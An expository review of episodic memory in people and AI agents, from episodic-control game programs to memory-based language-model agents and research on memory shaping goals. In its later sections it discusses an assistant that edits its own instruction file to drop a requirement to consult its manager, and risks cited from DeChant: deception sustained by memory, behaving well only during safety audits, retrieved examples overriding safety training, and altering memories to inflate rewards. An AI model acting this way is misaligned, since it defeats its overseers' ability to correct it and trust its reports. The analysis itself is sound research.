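People can learn from one success. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, after reaching a goal once, volunteers repeated the right action 85% of the time when they next met a situation two steps away from it, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Episodic control predicts this result, but so do methods that use eligibility traces, which are temporary records of recent actions that let a single reward strengthen all those actions at once.

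### A table of the best returns

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the idea into a program that could play video games. It keeps a table with an entry for each situation s and action a, and after each game it updates the entries for everything it did:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} R & \text{if the pair is new} \\ \max\{Q(s,a),\, R\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

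Here R is the return that followed the action in the game just played. The entry can never go down, so if the same action in the same situation brings returns of 4, 7 and 2 in successive games, the entry will be 4, then 7, then 7 again.

For a situation that isn't in the table, the program finds the k most similar situations in which it took the action and averages their entries:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

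In one version, the program reduces each screen image to 64 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves how far apart two images are. It then estimates the value of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate, except for one move in 200, when it acts at random. When the game ends, it works back from the last step to the first, calculating each return and updating the table. Blundell and colleagues note that this resembles the backward replay seen in rats.

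On five Atari games, the program learned faster at the start than three others that train neural networks by gradual adjustment, though some of those overtook it later on Q*bert and River Raid. But Atari games suit this method unusually well because they have no randomness and begin from one of only thirty positions. As a result, the share of situations that exactly matched an entry in the table ranged from 10% in Frostbite and River Raid to 60% in Q*bert, so a program could do well largely by repeating its old games.

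The researchers therefore also used three-dimensional mazes, where fewer than 0.1% of situations matched exactly and the program had to rely on similar ones. In the easiest maze, the task was to collect apples, and a neural-network program called A3C eventually overtook the episodic program. When there were also lemons to avoid, A3C needed over 40 million steps to reach a level that the episodic program had reached in under 3 million frames. The hardest maze had an apple at one end and lemons at the other three, with coloured signs pointing to the apple. The episodic program's average score rose above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, but A3C's never did. Finding the apple was so rare that it barely changed A3C's behaviour, whereas the episodic program needed only one success to fill in its table.

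### Learned keys

A random projection treats every part of the image alike, so if two screens differ only by a tiny bullet, the program will treat them as almost identical, even though the player needs to dodge in one of them. In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to describe each screen by a list of numbers, called a key, and used the rewards in the game to adjust the network. Screens that require the same action should end up with similar keys, whether or not they look alike.

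The program has a separate memory for each action, containing keys and estimated values. To judge an action, it compares the current key h with the 50 nearest keys in that action's memory and takes a weighted average of their values:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i Q_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + \delta}$$

The last formula makes closer keys count for more, and δ is a small constant (0.001) that prevents division by zero.

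Pritzel and colleagues also replaced the maximum. Their program adds up the rewards it really received over the next N = 100 steps and then adds the best value that its memory offers for the situation it has reached by then:

$$Q^{(N)}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^N \max_b Q(s_{t+N},b)$$

If the key is already in memory, the old value moves part of the way towards the new one, at a rate α:

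$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(Q^{(N)} - Q_i)$$

An entry's value can now fall as well as rise. It can also combine experience from different games, because the value added after step 100 comes from similar situations in memory. The program can therefore learn that an opening was good even if the game went wrong later. So although the method is built for repetition, it also joins separate experiences to some extent, which the view of memory as material for imagination emphasises.

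People probably don't do anything like this. Lengyel and Dayan had already pointed out that averaging over many similar episodes produces a sort of general knowledge, and they thought such averaging psychologically implausible because people struggle to recall several closely related episodes at once.

### Fast starts in 57 games

Pritzel and colleagues compared their program with six others on 57 Atari games. The table shows each program's median score across the games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. DQN is the neural-network program that made Atari a standard test, and Prioritised Replay is a version of DQN that trains more often on its most informative experiences.

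| Frames played | Neural Episodic Control | Model-Free Episodic Control | Prioritised Replay | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −2.4% | −0.7% |
| 4 million | 36.0% | 26.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 22.4% | 15.7% |
| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 89.0% | 52.7% |

By 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, Prioritised Replay had moved ahead. The episodic programs lost their lead sooner on the mean score, which a few very high results can pull up. By 20 million frames, Neural Episodic Control averaged 122%, against 165% for Prioritised Replay and 274% for Retrace, another DQN variant.

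Part of the episodic program's early lead came from how the programs handled rewards, not from memory. DQN and its relatives limit every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so large and small rewards can count the same. In Ms. Pac-Man they mostly collected small items, while the episodic program made its enemies vulnerable and attacked them for the bigger reward. But the episodic program also learned much faster at Pong and Boxing, where rewards already lie within those limits, so memory must have helped too.

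These results are no longer competitive among game-playing programs, but they fit Lengyel and Dayan's prediction well. They also include the comparison with slow value learning that the 2007 simulations left out.

### Changing one return

Suppose an agent using Model-Free Episodic Control meets a new situation and compares it with the three nearest stored ones. In those situations, action A brought returns of 9, 6 and 3, and action B brought 5 each time. The averages are 6 for A and 5 for B, so the agent takes A. If somebody changed the stored 9 to a 0, the average for A would drop to 3 and the agent would take B.

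The agent's reward function hasn't changed, and the agent still chooses the action it expects to earn the most, but it is wrong about how much A earns. An observer who saw only the agent's choices might conclude that it had come to prefer whatever B leads to. Changing the 9 to any value below 6, not just to 0, would bring A's average below 5.

Under the distance-weighted rule, the effect of changing a record also depends on how close its situation is to the current one. Suppose A's returns of 9, 6 and 3 come from situations at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4. Ignoring the tiny δ, their relative weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and A's value is about 7.3. Changing the nearest return to 0 lowers this value to about 2.1, while changing the farthest to 0 lowers it only to about 6.9, and the agent still takes A.

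How long the damage lasts depends on the update rule. With the maximum rule, the false 0 will return to 9 the next time the agent takes A in that old situation and does as well as before. But the agent has less reason to take A in that situation or similar ones, and it rarely acts at random. A false 90 in place of the 9 would be worse, because poor results can't lower it, and it would stay until the program ran out of room and discarded the entry. Neural Episodic Control would gradually correct the false 90 if the same situation kept coming up. With α at 0.5 and real returns of 9, the entry would go from 90 to 49.5, then 29.3, then 19.1.

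An agent like this could also fail an outcome devaluation test, just as a rat could if it replayed an outdated reward. Lengyel and Dayan regard their episodic controller as goal-directed because the episode it recalls includes the final outcome. That is reasonable if the episode records which food the rat got, because the rat can then check whether it still wants that food. But an entry in Blundell and colleagues' table is only a number, and under the maximum rule it would stay high even after the agent tried the food again and suffered for it.

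Likewise, the invoice assistant can check a record that reads "paid Halden within five days, earned 2% discount" against the notice that the discount has ended, but it can't check one that reads "paid Halden early, good result". Anyone who shortens records to save space should probably keep the specific result.

### Luck and false resemblance

Keeping only the best return from each action works badly when rewards depend on chance. For example, an agent might choose between a lever that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and a lever that always gives 3. After seven tries, there is a 52% chance that the first lever has given its reward at least once. Once it has, the table lists 10 for the first lever and 3 for the second, so the agent keeps pressing the first even though its average reward is only 1.

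Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would make an agent strongly risk-seeking in such an environment. They tried storing the latest return instead of the highest, but it did worse in preliminary experiments. That isn't surprising in games without randomness, where an agent that has achieved a high return once can achieve it again. The researchers argue that much of ordinary life is similar, since someone who leaves a room and comes back usually finds the same room. Supplier payments are less predictable. An assistant that once paid a doubtful invoice without checking it may have avoided bad consequences only by luck.

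Similarity can also mislead, and learned keys don't entirely solve the problem, because the program can learn which differences matter only from rewards it has already received. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) adds a language model that enriches the description of each situation with general knowledge, because human episodes also contain such knowledge. The description might then mark a change of bank details as more important than a change of letterhead, even if no stored record shows this. But good descriptions don't help much with outdated records. Luo and colleagues point out that old information often fails without any obvious sign, and that the search can still rank it as highly relevant.

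An agent that repeats its successes may also never find anything better. *Why might animals remember?* describes a comparison by Zeng and colleagues of three learners: an episodic controller, a learner that replays past experience offline, and a learner with no episodic memory. The episodic controller learned fastest, but it explored less and tended to get stuck on a decent solution. The replaying learner did better in the long run.

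One response is to use episodic control only while it has the advantage. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) criticises Blundell and colleagues' program and its successors for relying on episodic estimates alone, without weighing them against a slower learner's estimates. This objection applies more to the programs than to the theory, since Lengyel and Dayan had always meant episodic control to be one system among several. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) combines episodic, habitual and planning methods in a single agent, which stores whole trajectories and plans over them when it chooses an action.

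Deleting records may also help. In the simulations in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, forgetting improved performance when the descriptions of situations carried some information about how those situations relate to one another. But an agent can also delete records it will need. Blundell and colleagues' program discards the entries it has gone longest without using, which could easily include a warning about a rare kind of fraud.

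### Learning which case to retrieve

A language model can copy a stored case, adapt it or ignore it, so a case that describes a success won't necessarily lead to another one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, therefore estimate the value of retrieving a case, where the Atari programs estimated the value of taking an action. Their agent stores each past task with its plan and an indication of whether it succeeded. For a new task it selects a case c from the store M, and the language model then decides what to do with that case in view:

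$$\pi(a \mid s,M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s,M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s,c)$$

The language model, p, never changes. All the learning takes place in μ, the rule for selecting cases, which favours cases with a higher estimated value Q:

$$\mu(c \mid s,M) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,M,c)/\alpha)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(Q(s,M,c')/\alpha)}$$

In this formula, α controls how much the agent varies its selection. With two cases valued at 0.8 and 0.6, it picks the better one 88% of the time if α is 0.1, but only 55% of the time if α is 1. Some variety is useful because the agent can't learn a case's value without sometimes retrieving it.

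After acting, the agent corrects the value of the case it used:

$$Q(s,M,c) \leftarrow Q(s,M,c) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s',M') - Q(s,M,c)\,\big]$$

Here η is the learning rate, r is the reward, and V is a smoothed version of the highest value among the cases available at the next step. Since two tasks rarely have the same wording, Zhou and colleagues use the weighted lookup from Neural Episodic Control. They estimate a case's value for the current task from earlier occasions when the agent retrieved it, giving more weight to occasions similar to the current task. Training adjusts the similarity measure.

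In 2025, Memento ranked first on the validation questions of GAIA, a test of long tasks that require tools. It answered 87.9% of them correctly within three tries and scored 79.4% on the private test set. Those scores reflect the whole system, including its search tools and the OpenAI models it ran on. The value of the stored cases shows more clearly on tasks of a kind the agent had not trained on, where they added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

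Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use a simpler rule. Each record contains a request, a summary of what the agent did, and a utility, which is a single number estimating how well things go when the agent retrieves the record. Retrieval has two stages. The software picks out the records whose requests are similar enough to the present one and then ranks them by a score:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

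The hats mean that the software has rescaled similarity and utility so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates. When λ is 0 only similarity counts, and when λ is 1 only utility does. Once the task is over, every record that was in the prompt gets the same kind of update:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Zhang and colleagues tested this on programming, household tasks in a text-based simulation, operating-system and database work, and very hard exam questions. They compared it with MemP, an earlier memory system that retrieves without learned values and was its strongest rival. Over repeated attempts, the share of tasks their agent solved at least once was 3.8 percentage points higher than MemP's. The gain was 6.2 points on both the household and the operating-system tasks. When they froze the store and gave the agent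 new tasks, its success rate was 2.8 points higher than MemP's. These improvements are modest, but they show that retrieving by similarity alone sometimes returns the wrong record.

They also prove that a record's utility settles, on average, at the true expected reward from retrieving it, and that its remaining variance is at most α/(2 − α) times the variance of the rewards, or about 5% when α is 0.1. The proof assumes that the language model stays fixed and that the mix of tasks doesn't change. A change of suppliers during an assistant's work would break the second assumption. Each record also has only one utility, averaged over all the situations in which the agent retrieves it. If the March approval leads to good decisions on small surcharges and bad ones on large surcharges, its utility will be middling for both. Memento's estimate varies with the task, so it can in principle distinguish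 the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues say that Schacter and Addis's work on imagination inspired their design. But their rule selects whole records by how well those records have worked, which is much closer to Lengyel and Dayan's account.

The rule also depends heavily on where r comes from. In the earlier retrieval example, the records of the Halden approval, the fraud and the cleaning invoice had similarities of 0.85, 0.62 and 0.55. Suppose their utilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, λ is 0.5 and α is 0.3. The fraud record then scores 0.50, ahead of the Halden approval at 0.34, so the assistant reads about the fraud and calls the supplier before paying.

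Suppose the firm's software gives a reward r of 1 if an invoice clears on the day it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The phone call takes until the next morning, so r is 0 and the fraud record's utility falls to 0.63. After a call about another invoice, it falls to 0.44. The Halden approval now scores 1.04 and the fraud record −0.92, so on the third doubtful invoice the assistant sees only a precedent for paying. Its instruction is still to pay only valid invoices. The calls may have prevented a loss, but r doesn't count prevented losses. The firm could base the reward on whether each payment later passed an audit, but the assistant might then wait months to learn anything from its records.

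## The view that memories help to set goals

On the third view, memories help to determine what an agent pursues as well as how it pursues it. In every system described so far, the goal came from outside the memory store. A person typed the landmarks for LM-Nav, the points came from the Atari games, and the firm set a reward of 1 for an invoice cleared on the day it arrived. People often form goals without being given them. A woman who decides at forty to retrain as a nurse will probably explain her decision by describing something that happened to her, such as the months she spent caring for her father.

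### The self-memory system

The fullest version of this view comes from research on how people remember their own lives. Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000), in *The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System*, describe a working self, which holds a person's current goals, and an autobiographical knowledge base, which holds what the person knows about their own past. Each time someone remembers an event, control processes construct the memory, refining their search cues as they go. Current goals guide this search, and the knowledge base in turn "grounds" the goals.

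Memories ground goals largely by ruling some out. A man who remembers failing every chemistry exam can't easily hold the goal of becoming a pharmacist. He may give up the goal, or he may start to remember the exams differently. According to *The Self and Autobiographical Memory* (Conway, Singer and Tagini, 2004), the working self makes memories that support a person's current self-image easy to recall, and may distort or suppress memories that undermine it. Accuracy matters most in the short term, since someone who couldn't remember locking the front door would keep going back to lock it. Most memories of this kind disappear quickly, many of them possibly during the next night's sleep, and the few that last help the person keep a coherent idea of who they are.

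Conway and colleagues also break a goal into three parts: a standard, a way of measuring how far the present situation is from it, and plans for changing that distance. The three views disagree about which of these parts memory affects. In the first two, memory supplies the plans. An outdated record can also distort the measurement, as when the invoice assistant relies on a record of an early-payment discount that has since ended. Only the third view holds that memory changes the standard.

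The evidence that memories help to set goals in people comes mostly from self-defining memories, which are vivid, emotional, often revisited, and connected to a lasting concern. Conway and colleagues cite a study in which young adults described important memories of relationships in two interviews over six months. The themes were moderately consistent, even when people chose different memories the second time. In another study, people described significant memories and, a month later, made up scenarios, and the same themes appeared in both. Conway and colleagues suggest that these themes begin in a person's goals and later influence which goals the person pursues.

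They also cite a study of students who had done community service. The more personal growth the students attributed to their memories of it, the more they emphasised "generative" goals, which concern contributing to other people's lives. But a student who already wanted to help people might both volunteer and remember volunteering as important. None of these studies tested whether changing a memory changes a goal.

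### Imagined futures and patience

Other researchers have changed what people have in mind and then measured their choices. They usually measure delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer it takes to arrive. A common formula is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose the choice is between €20 now and €29 in 91 days. With a k of 0.01 per day, the later reward is worth about €15, so the person takes the €20. With a k of 0.004 it is worth about €21, and the person waits. The switch comes at a k of about 0.005.

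Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, gave volunteers choices of this kind in a brain scanner. In one condition, they also showed volunteers reminders of events from their own lives. Volunteers discounted delayed rewards less steeply with the reminders, and the change was larger in those who reported more spontaneous imagery. In *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents*, reminders of events that adolescents had planned also reduced discounting, with an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, close to the 0.40 in an earlier study of young adults.

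*Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, combined 58 studies with a total of 3,882 participants. The average increase in patience from imagining a future event was also 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). If patience follows a bell curve, about 67% of people who imagine a future event will be more patient than the average person who doesn't. The effect was similar for money (0.46) and for choices that affect health, such as smoking or eating (0.39). It varied more with what people imagined and who they were.

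| Studies compared | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Positive events | 0.52 |
| Neutral events | 0.18 |
| Negative events | −0.18 |
| Events tied to the delayed reward | 0.71 |
| Future events in general | 0.39 |
| People prone to impulsive choices | 0.60 |
| Other people | 0.37 |

The effects for neutral and negative events were not statistically significant, and very few experimenters had asked for negative ones.

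Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which can make the average effect look too large. Rösch and colleagues found several unpublished experiments, whose average effect was 0.31 and not statistically significant. One method of correcting for missing studies lowered the overall figure to 0.30, still clearly above zero. A second method gave 0.43, almost the same as the uncorrected figure. A third gave 0.68, though that method can be unreliable when results vary this much between studies.

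### Could a hint explain it?

People who imagine a future event before choosing between money now and money later can probably guess that the experimenter hopes for patient choices. To test whether this explains the effect, Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants could have guessed each study's purpose. The effect was 0.53 where guessing was hardest, 0.20 in the middle group and 0.38 where it was easiest. If participants were just trying to please the experimenter, the effect should generally have been larger where the purpose was easier to guess. Rösch and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rung and Madden in which imagining the future had a larger effect than a control condition designed to create a stronger expectation of patience.

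Imagining a specific future event seems to increase patience more than just thinking about the future. The effect was 0.55 in studies whose control group also thought about the future but didn't picture a particular episode. Reminders of other weighty subjects don't seem to have the same effect. Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, tried to reproduce three published effects on patience. They reproduced the effect of imagining future events, but not the effects of thinking about death or seeing images of poverty.

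People with amnesia provide a more direct test. Rösch and colleagues report that people with damage to the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, are ordinarily about as willing to wait for a reward as other people. But prompting them to imagine a future event does not make them more willing to wait. So people don't need episodic memory to wait for a reward, though they seem to need it for imagination to change how long they will wait.

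A form of cueing may still explain part of the effect. In *It's about time*, 84 people in two experiments imagined events on dates that sometimes matched the date of a reward on offer. They became more patient when the imagined date matched the later reward, and more impulsive when it matched the sooner of two delayed rewards. Imagining an event on a date seems to make a reward due then more attractive, which is different from making people care more about the future in general. The experiments also gave some evidence of a general effect, since more vivid imaginings went with more patience at long delays whether or not the dates matched.

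In Mattar and Daw's theory of replay, the discount rate is a fixed part of what the agent is trying to maximise. If a few moments of imagining can change a person's discount rate, then part of what that person is trying to maximise depends on memory. This is the best experimental support from people for the third view. But Rösch and colleagues mention the possibility that vivid imagining makes a future reward seem more certain to arrive, which would change the person's beliefs without changing their goal. Kinley (2024) argues that the most obvious explanation, that people simulate the reward and so appreciate its value, may not be the best one.

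The experimenters chose the rewards in these experiments, so nobody acquired a new goal. In *Narrative episodic future thinking reduces delay discounting and enhances goal salience*, Boucher, Skinner and Chan (2025) report that imagining the future made people's goals more prominent in their minds. This suggests that imagining the future mostly strengthens goals people already have.

Retrieving memories alone may not have this effect. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) asked people to recall past events. In the first experiment, they became more patient on one standard measure but not on another, and in the third they did not become more patient. An agent's memory store returns records of past tasks, so if models resemble people in this respect, the model would have to use those records to imagine something before they changed how it weighs the future.

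### Taking the next target from experience

Some AI agents get their targets from their own records. In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced Hindsight Experience Replay, a training method for agents that rarely reach their targets. Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to point A, and it earns −1 for every step until the puck arrives and 0 when it does. If the puck stops at point B, the robot has a long list of −1s and no example of success. The method stores the attempt a second time, with B written in as the target:

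$$r(s,g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is at the target } g \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The final step now earns 0, so the robot learns something about how to reach B, and after enough attempts it can reach A as well. In a simpler test, the agent had to turn one string of ones and zeros into another by flipping one digit at a time. An ordinary DQN program could do this only for strings of up to 13 digits, but one trained with relabelled targets could handle 50.

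Memory supplies targets here only during training. Afterward, a person still tells the robot where to push the puck. The rule that compares the puck's position with the target also stays fixed, and the agent needs it to calculate the new rewards.

Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues developed Go-Explore for Atari games with very rare rewards. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached and how it got there. It picks one, favouring places it has seldom visited, returns to it, explores from there and adds anything new to the archive. In one version it returns by reloading the saved game, but in another it has to travel there, so the stored place becomes a target for the agent to pursue. Deleting a place from the archive would remove that target. The designers still determine how the program picks places, and the game's score determines which discoveries count as success.

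Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues (2023), replaces the fixed rule with a language model that proposes tasks for an agent playing Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools. The prompt always tells the model to discover as many different things as possible. It also lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks the agent has completed or failed. An agent with a wooden pickaxe and some stone might get the task of making a stone pickaxe. If it fails, Voyager records the failure and the model can propose something easier. When Wang and colleagues used a random order of tasks instead, the agent discovered 93% fewer items. Part of that drop probably came from attempting tasks before it had the right tools, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of memory alone.

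Memories do the most to set goals in the simulated town built by Park and colleagues, because its characters have no score to maximise. Besides recording events, each character's software periodically writes reflections. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the model reads the latest 100 records and suggests three general questions about them. It then retrieves records relevant to each question, draws conclusions from them, and stores these reflections with the other records. For example, it might conclude from a student's many hours in the library that he is dedicated to his research. Later reflections can build on that conclusion.

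Each morning the model also writes a plan for the day, using a description of the character and a summary of the day before. It starts with a few broad activities and divides them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan goes into the store, where the software can retrieve and revise it when something unexpected happens.

Park and colleagues gave only one character, the café worker Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited people as she met them, and they told others. Twelve characters received invitations, and five turned up. Those five got the goal of attending from memory, because a record of a conversation led them to plan to attend and then to walk across town. The other seven had also heard the invitation but stayed away, which shows that a record can suggest a goal without the agent adopting it. Three of them explained in interviews that they had other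 commitments, while the rest had expressed interest but never planned to go.

The daily plans are subordinate to a paragraph the researchers wrote to describe each character and to the request that the model behave as such a person would.

### Instrumental goals under a fixed objective

A defender of the first two views can accept all of this. The stone pickaxe and the seldom-visited corner of an Atari game are instrumental goals, and memory affects the choice of them as it affects the choice of any other means. On this reading, memory changes the agent's plan while its purpose stays the same, and proponents of the third view confuse the two.

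Memories don't seem to change the highest objectives in Hindsight Experience Replay and Go-Explore, because those objectives are formulas or scores that treat a result the same way whatever is in the store. Voyager and the simulated town are less clear, because their highest objectives are sentences. Voyager's instruction to discover different things doesn't settle whether to dig for diamonds or tame a wolf, and a character description in the simulated town may not mention parties. The vaguer the instruction, the more the agent's behavior depends on its records, and the harder it is to show that the agent has departed from what it was supposed to do.

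Outcome devaluation could help to separate the two readings. Suppose Voyager's records led it to collect iron, and an experimenter then made further iron useless for discovering anything new. If Voyager stopped collecting iron, it would have been treating iron as a means. If it continued, iron might have become a goal, but habit could also explain the behavior, as with the invoice assistant's early payments.

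The same objection applies to people. The woman who retrains as a nurse may always have wanted to be useful, and the months beside her father may only have shown her how. Conway and colleagues describe the working self as a hierarchy of goals and subgoals, but their evidence doesn't show whether memory affects the highest goals.

### Instructions the agent can rewrite

The objection holds only if the chosen target serves a higher goal or instruction that the memory store can't alter. But some agents keep their instructions, or a description of themselves, in files they can edit. MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the model a block of text describing its own persona and another describing the user. Both stay in the prompt, and the model can call functions to add to or replace the text.

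OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, reads a file named SOUL.md at the start of a session. The template in its documentation describes the assistant's character and principles. Under this template, the assistant may update the file as it learns who it is, and should tell the user when it does. According to its documentation, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads into its context both instruction files that people write and separate notes that it writes for itself.

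In the notation used earlier, the stated goal g was separate from the store M. With an editable instruction file, the goal becomes something the agent reads from the store:

$$g_t = G(M_t)$$

G is the step that reads the file. Since the update rule U can rewrite the file, what happens in one task can change the goal of the next.

Suppose the invoice assistant has such a file, which starts with an instruction to ask the manager about anything unusual. After forty approved surcharges, the assistant adds a line that Halden surcharges are routine and need no approval. It might have meant this as a note about Halden, but in the next session the model reads the line among its instructions and has no particular reason to treat it as less binding than the original instruction. If the assistant later shortens the file and drops the original instruction, nothing in the store will show that the firm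 ever wanted it to ask.

Even then, the model's weights, which carry whatever its makers trained it to do or refuse, don't change. The makers may also add instructions that the agent can't edit, and the software may require a person's approval for large payments whatever the file contains. The makers' documentation establishes only what these agents can change. Experiments are needed to find out how often they rewrite their own aims in practice, and in which direction.

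### DeChant's case for caution

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) argues that giving agents memories of what they have done creates new dangers, including deception. An agent can deny everything without memory, but it can keep up a false story for weeks only if it remembers what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was about three times as likely to deceive strategically when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is fairly weak evidence about episodic memory, because a scratchpad holds notes on the current task, not records of earlier ones.

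Memory could also help an agent evade inspection. If it remembered enough safety audits, it could learn when they happen and what they test, and behave well only during them. DeChant's other worry about remembering too much is privacy. One family member could use a household robot to spy on another, and companies or governments might want its records as well.

The danger most relevant to goals is unpredictability, because nobody can know before an agent starts work which memories it will collect or how it will combine them. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Asked later to bake cookies, the robot walks into the neighbour's apartment and takes some, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. The robot still has the goal it was given but pursues it in the wrong way. However, DeChant also points to experiments in which examples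 placed in a prompt overrode a model's safety training, with several hundred examples working especially well. A set of retrieved episodes might do the same, whether an attacker chose them or they came together by accident. Memory would then weaken the agent's safety training, which does not change when the agent rewrites its instruction file.

DeChant acknowledges that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed systems, and also sees advantages in memory. An agent's records can show its users what it did while nobody was watching. Ideally they would also show which goals the agent was representing when it acted, which might help explain why the invoice assistant stopped asking questions. Users can also withhold an agent's history from it fairly easily, because that history is available only from its store, whereas an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact.

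To keep these advantages, DeChant proposes that people should be able to understand an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. The agent itself should not be able to alter a memory once it has formed. Otherwise, an agent that earns rewards by reporting on its own performance might find it easier to change its memories than to perform better.

That last rule conflicts with much of current practice. Du describes well-designed stores as revising and deleting old records, and in many systems the agent's own model does this work. Under a strict version of the rule, the invoice assistant would keep every duplicate and mistake until a person removed them. An assistant like OpenClaw would also be forbidden to revise its description of itself, which it is invited to do in the template.

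## Do agents recombine retrieved episodes or copy them?

If agents use retrieved records as material for imagining futures, they should be able to build plans that no single record contains, whereas if they use records as precedents, their output should stay close to the most similar record, including its mistakes. The view that memories help set goals predicts neither result, since an agent could pursue a new goal by recombining records or copying one.

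### Three agents and four rules

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied which records an agent should keep, and came close to testing whether agents recombine retrieved episodes or copy them. It used three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records and is shown four past tasks each time. AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds and is shown one. CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic, picks the most likely of 34 categories, mostly types of attack, and is shown three. Each agent began with 100 or 180 records and then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks.

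The researchers compared four rules for adding new records. Under the first, the store stayed fixed, and under the second, the agent stored everything it did. The third, "coarse" rule let a language model judge which results were good enough to keep. The fourth, "strict" rule imitated a careful human checker by comparing each result with the known correct answer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

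| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Coarse selection | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

Storing everything made EHRAgent and AgentDriver perform worse than storing nothing new, while strict selection more than doubled EHRAgent's success rate. AgentDriver ended with almost the same number of records under the coarse and strict rules, yet its success rate differed by nearly 14 percentage points, so the difference came from whether the records were correct, not how many there were. The strict rule requires the correct answer after every task, which a firm rarely has when it pays an invoice, so its results show what very good checking could achieve.

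### Following the nearest record

Xiong and colleagues then measured two similarities for each task: how closely the new request resembled the retrieved one, and how closely the new output resembled the retrieved output. For EHRAgent's outputs they used software that detects plagiarised code. For AgentDriver they used the formula

$$\text{output similarity} = \exp(-\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert^2)$$

where v₁ and v₂ are two paths. Identical paths score 1, paths a distance of 0.5 apart score 0.78, and paths a distance of 1 apart score 0.37.

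As their memory stores grew, the agents found closer matches to each request, and their outputs became more like the retrieved ones. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, an agent's tendency to produce output similar to a retrieved record's when the two tasks are similar. This is roughly what the precedent view predicts.

The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers. Two clinicians who ask nearly the same question need nearly the same code, so an agent might write a similar program without having seen the first. The researchers also plotted running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and two averages that both rise as the store fills will correlate however the agent uses its records. For AgentDriver, the paper's appendix describes the output score as comparing the predicted path with the correct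 path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying, though this may only be a wording error.

The set-up also made recombination hard to do or to detect. AgentDriver received one record at a time, so it could combine that record only with general knowledge. EHRAgent received four, but the score compared its new program only with the record whose request was closest, so code assembled from all four would have looked like a poor copy of that one.

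Agents didn't follow every record, either. Some records closely resembled the new request, but the agent's output was quite different from the outputs in those records. Xiong and colleagues deleted many of these records in a later experiment, when they removed every record that had repeatedly led to poor results. Under the strict rule, this raised EHRAgent's success rate from about 39% to 42.65%. When they also deleted records that the agent had stopped retrieving, the rate reached 42.88% with only 248 records.

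### How one mistake becomes many

Xiong and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention on AgentDriver. They let the agent retrieve the same records for each task as before, but replaced the path it had stored in each record with the correct one. The agent with corrected records did better from the start, and its lead over the ordinary agent grew during the run when it stored everything or used the coarse judge. The correction should have made little difference if the agent had been taking only a general idea from its records.

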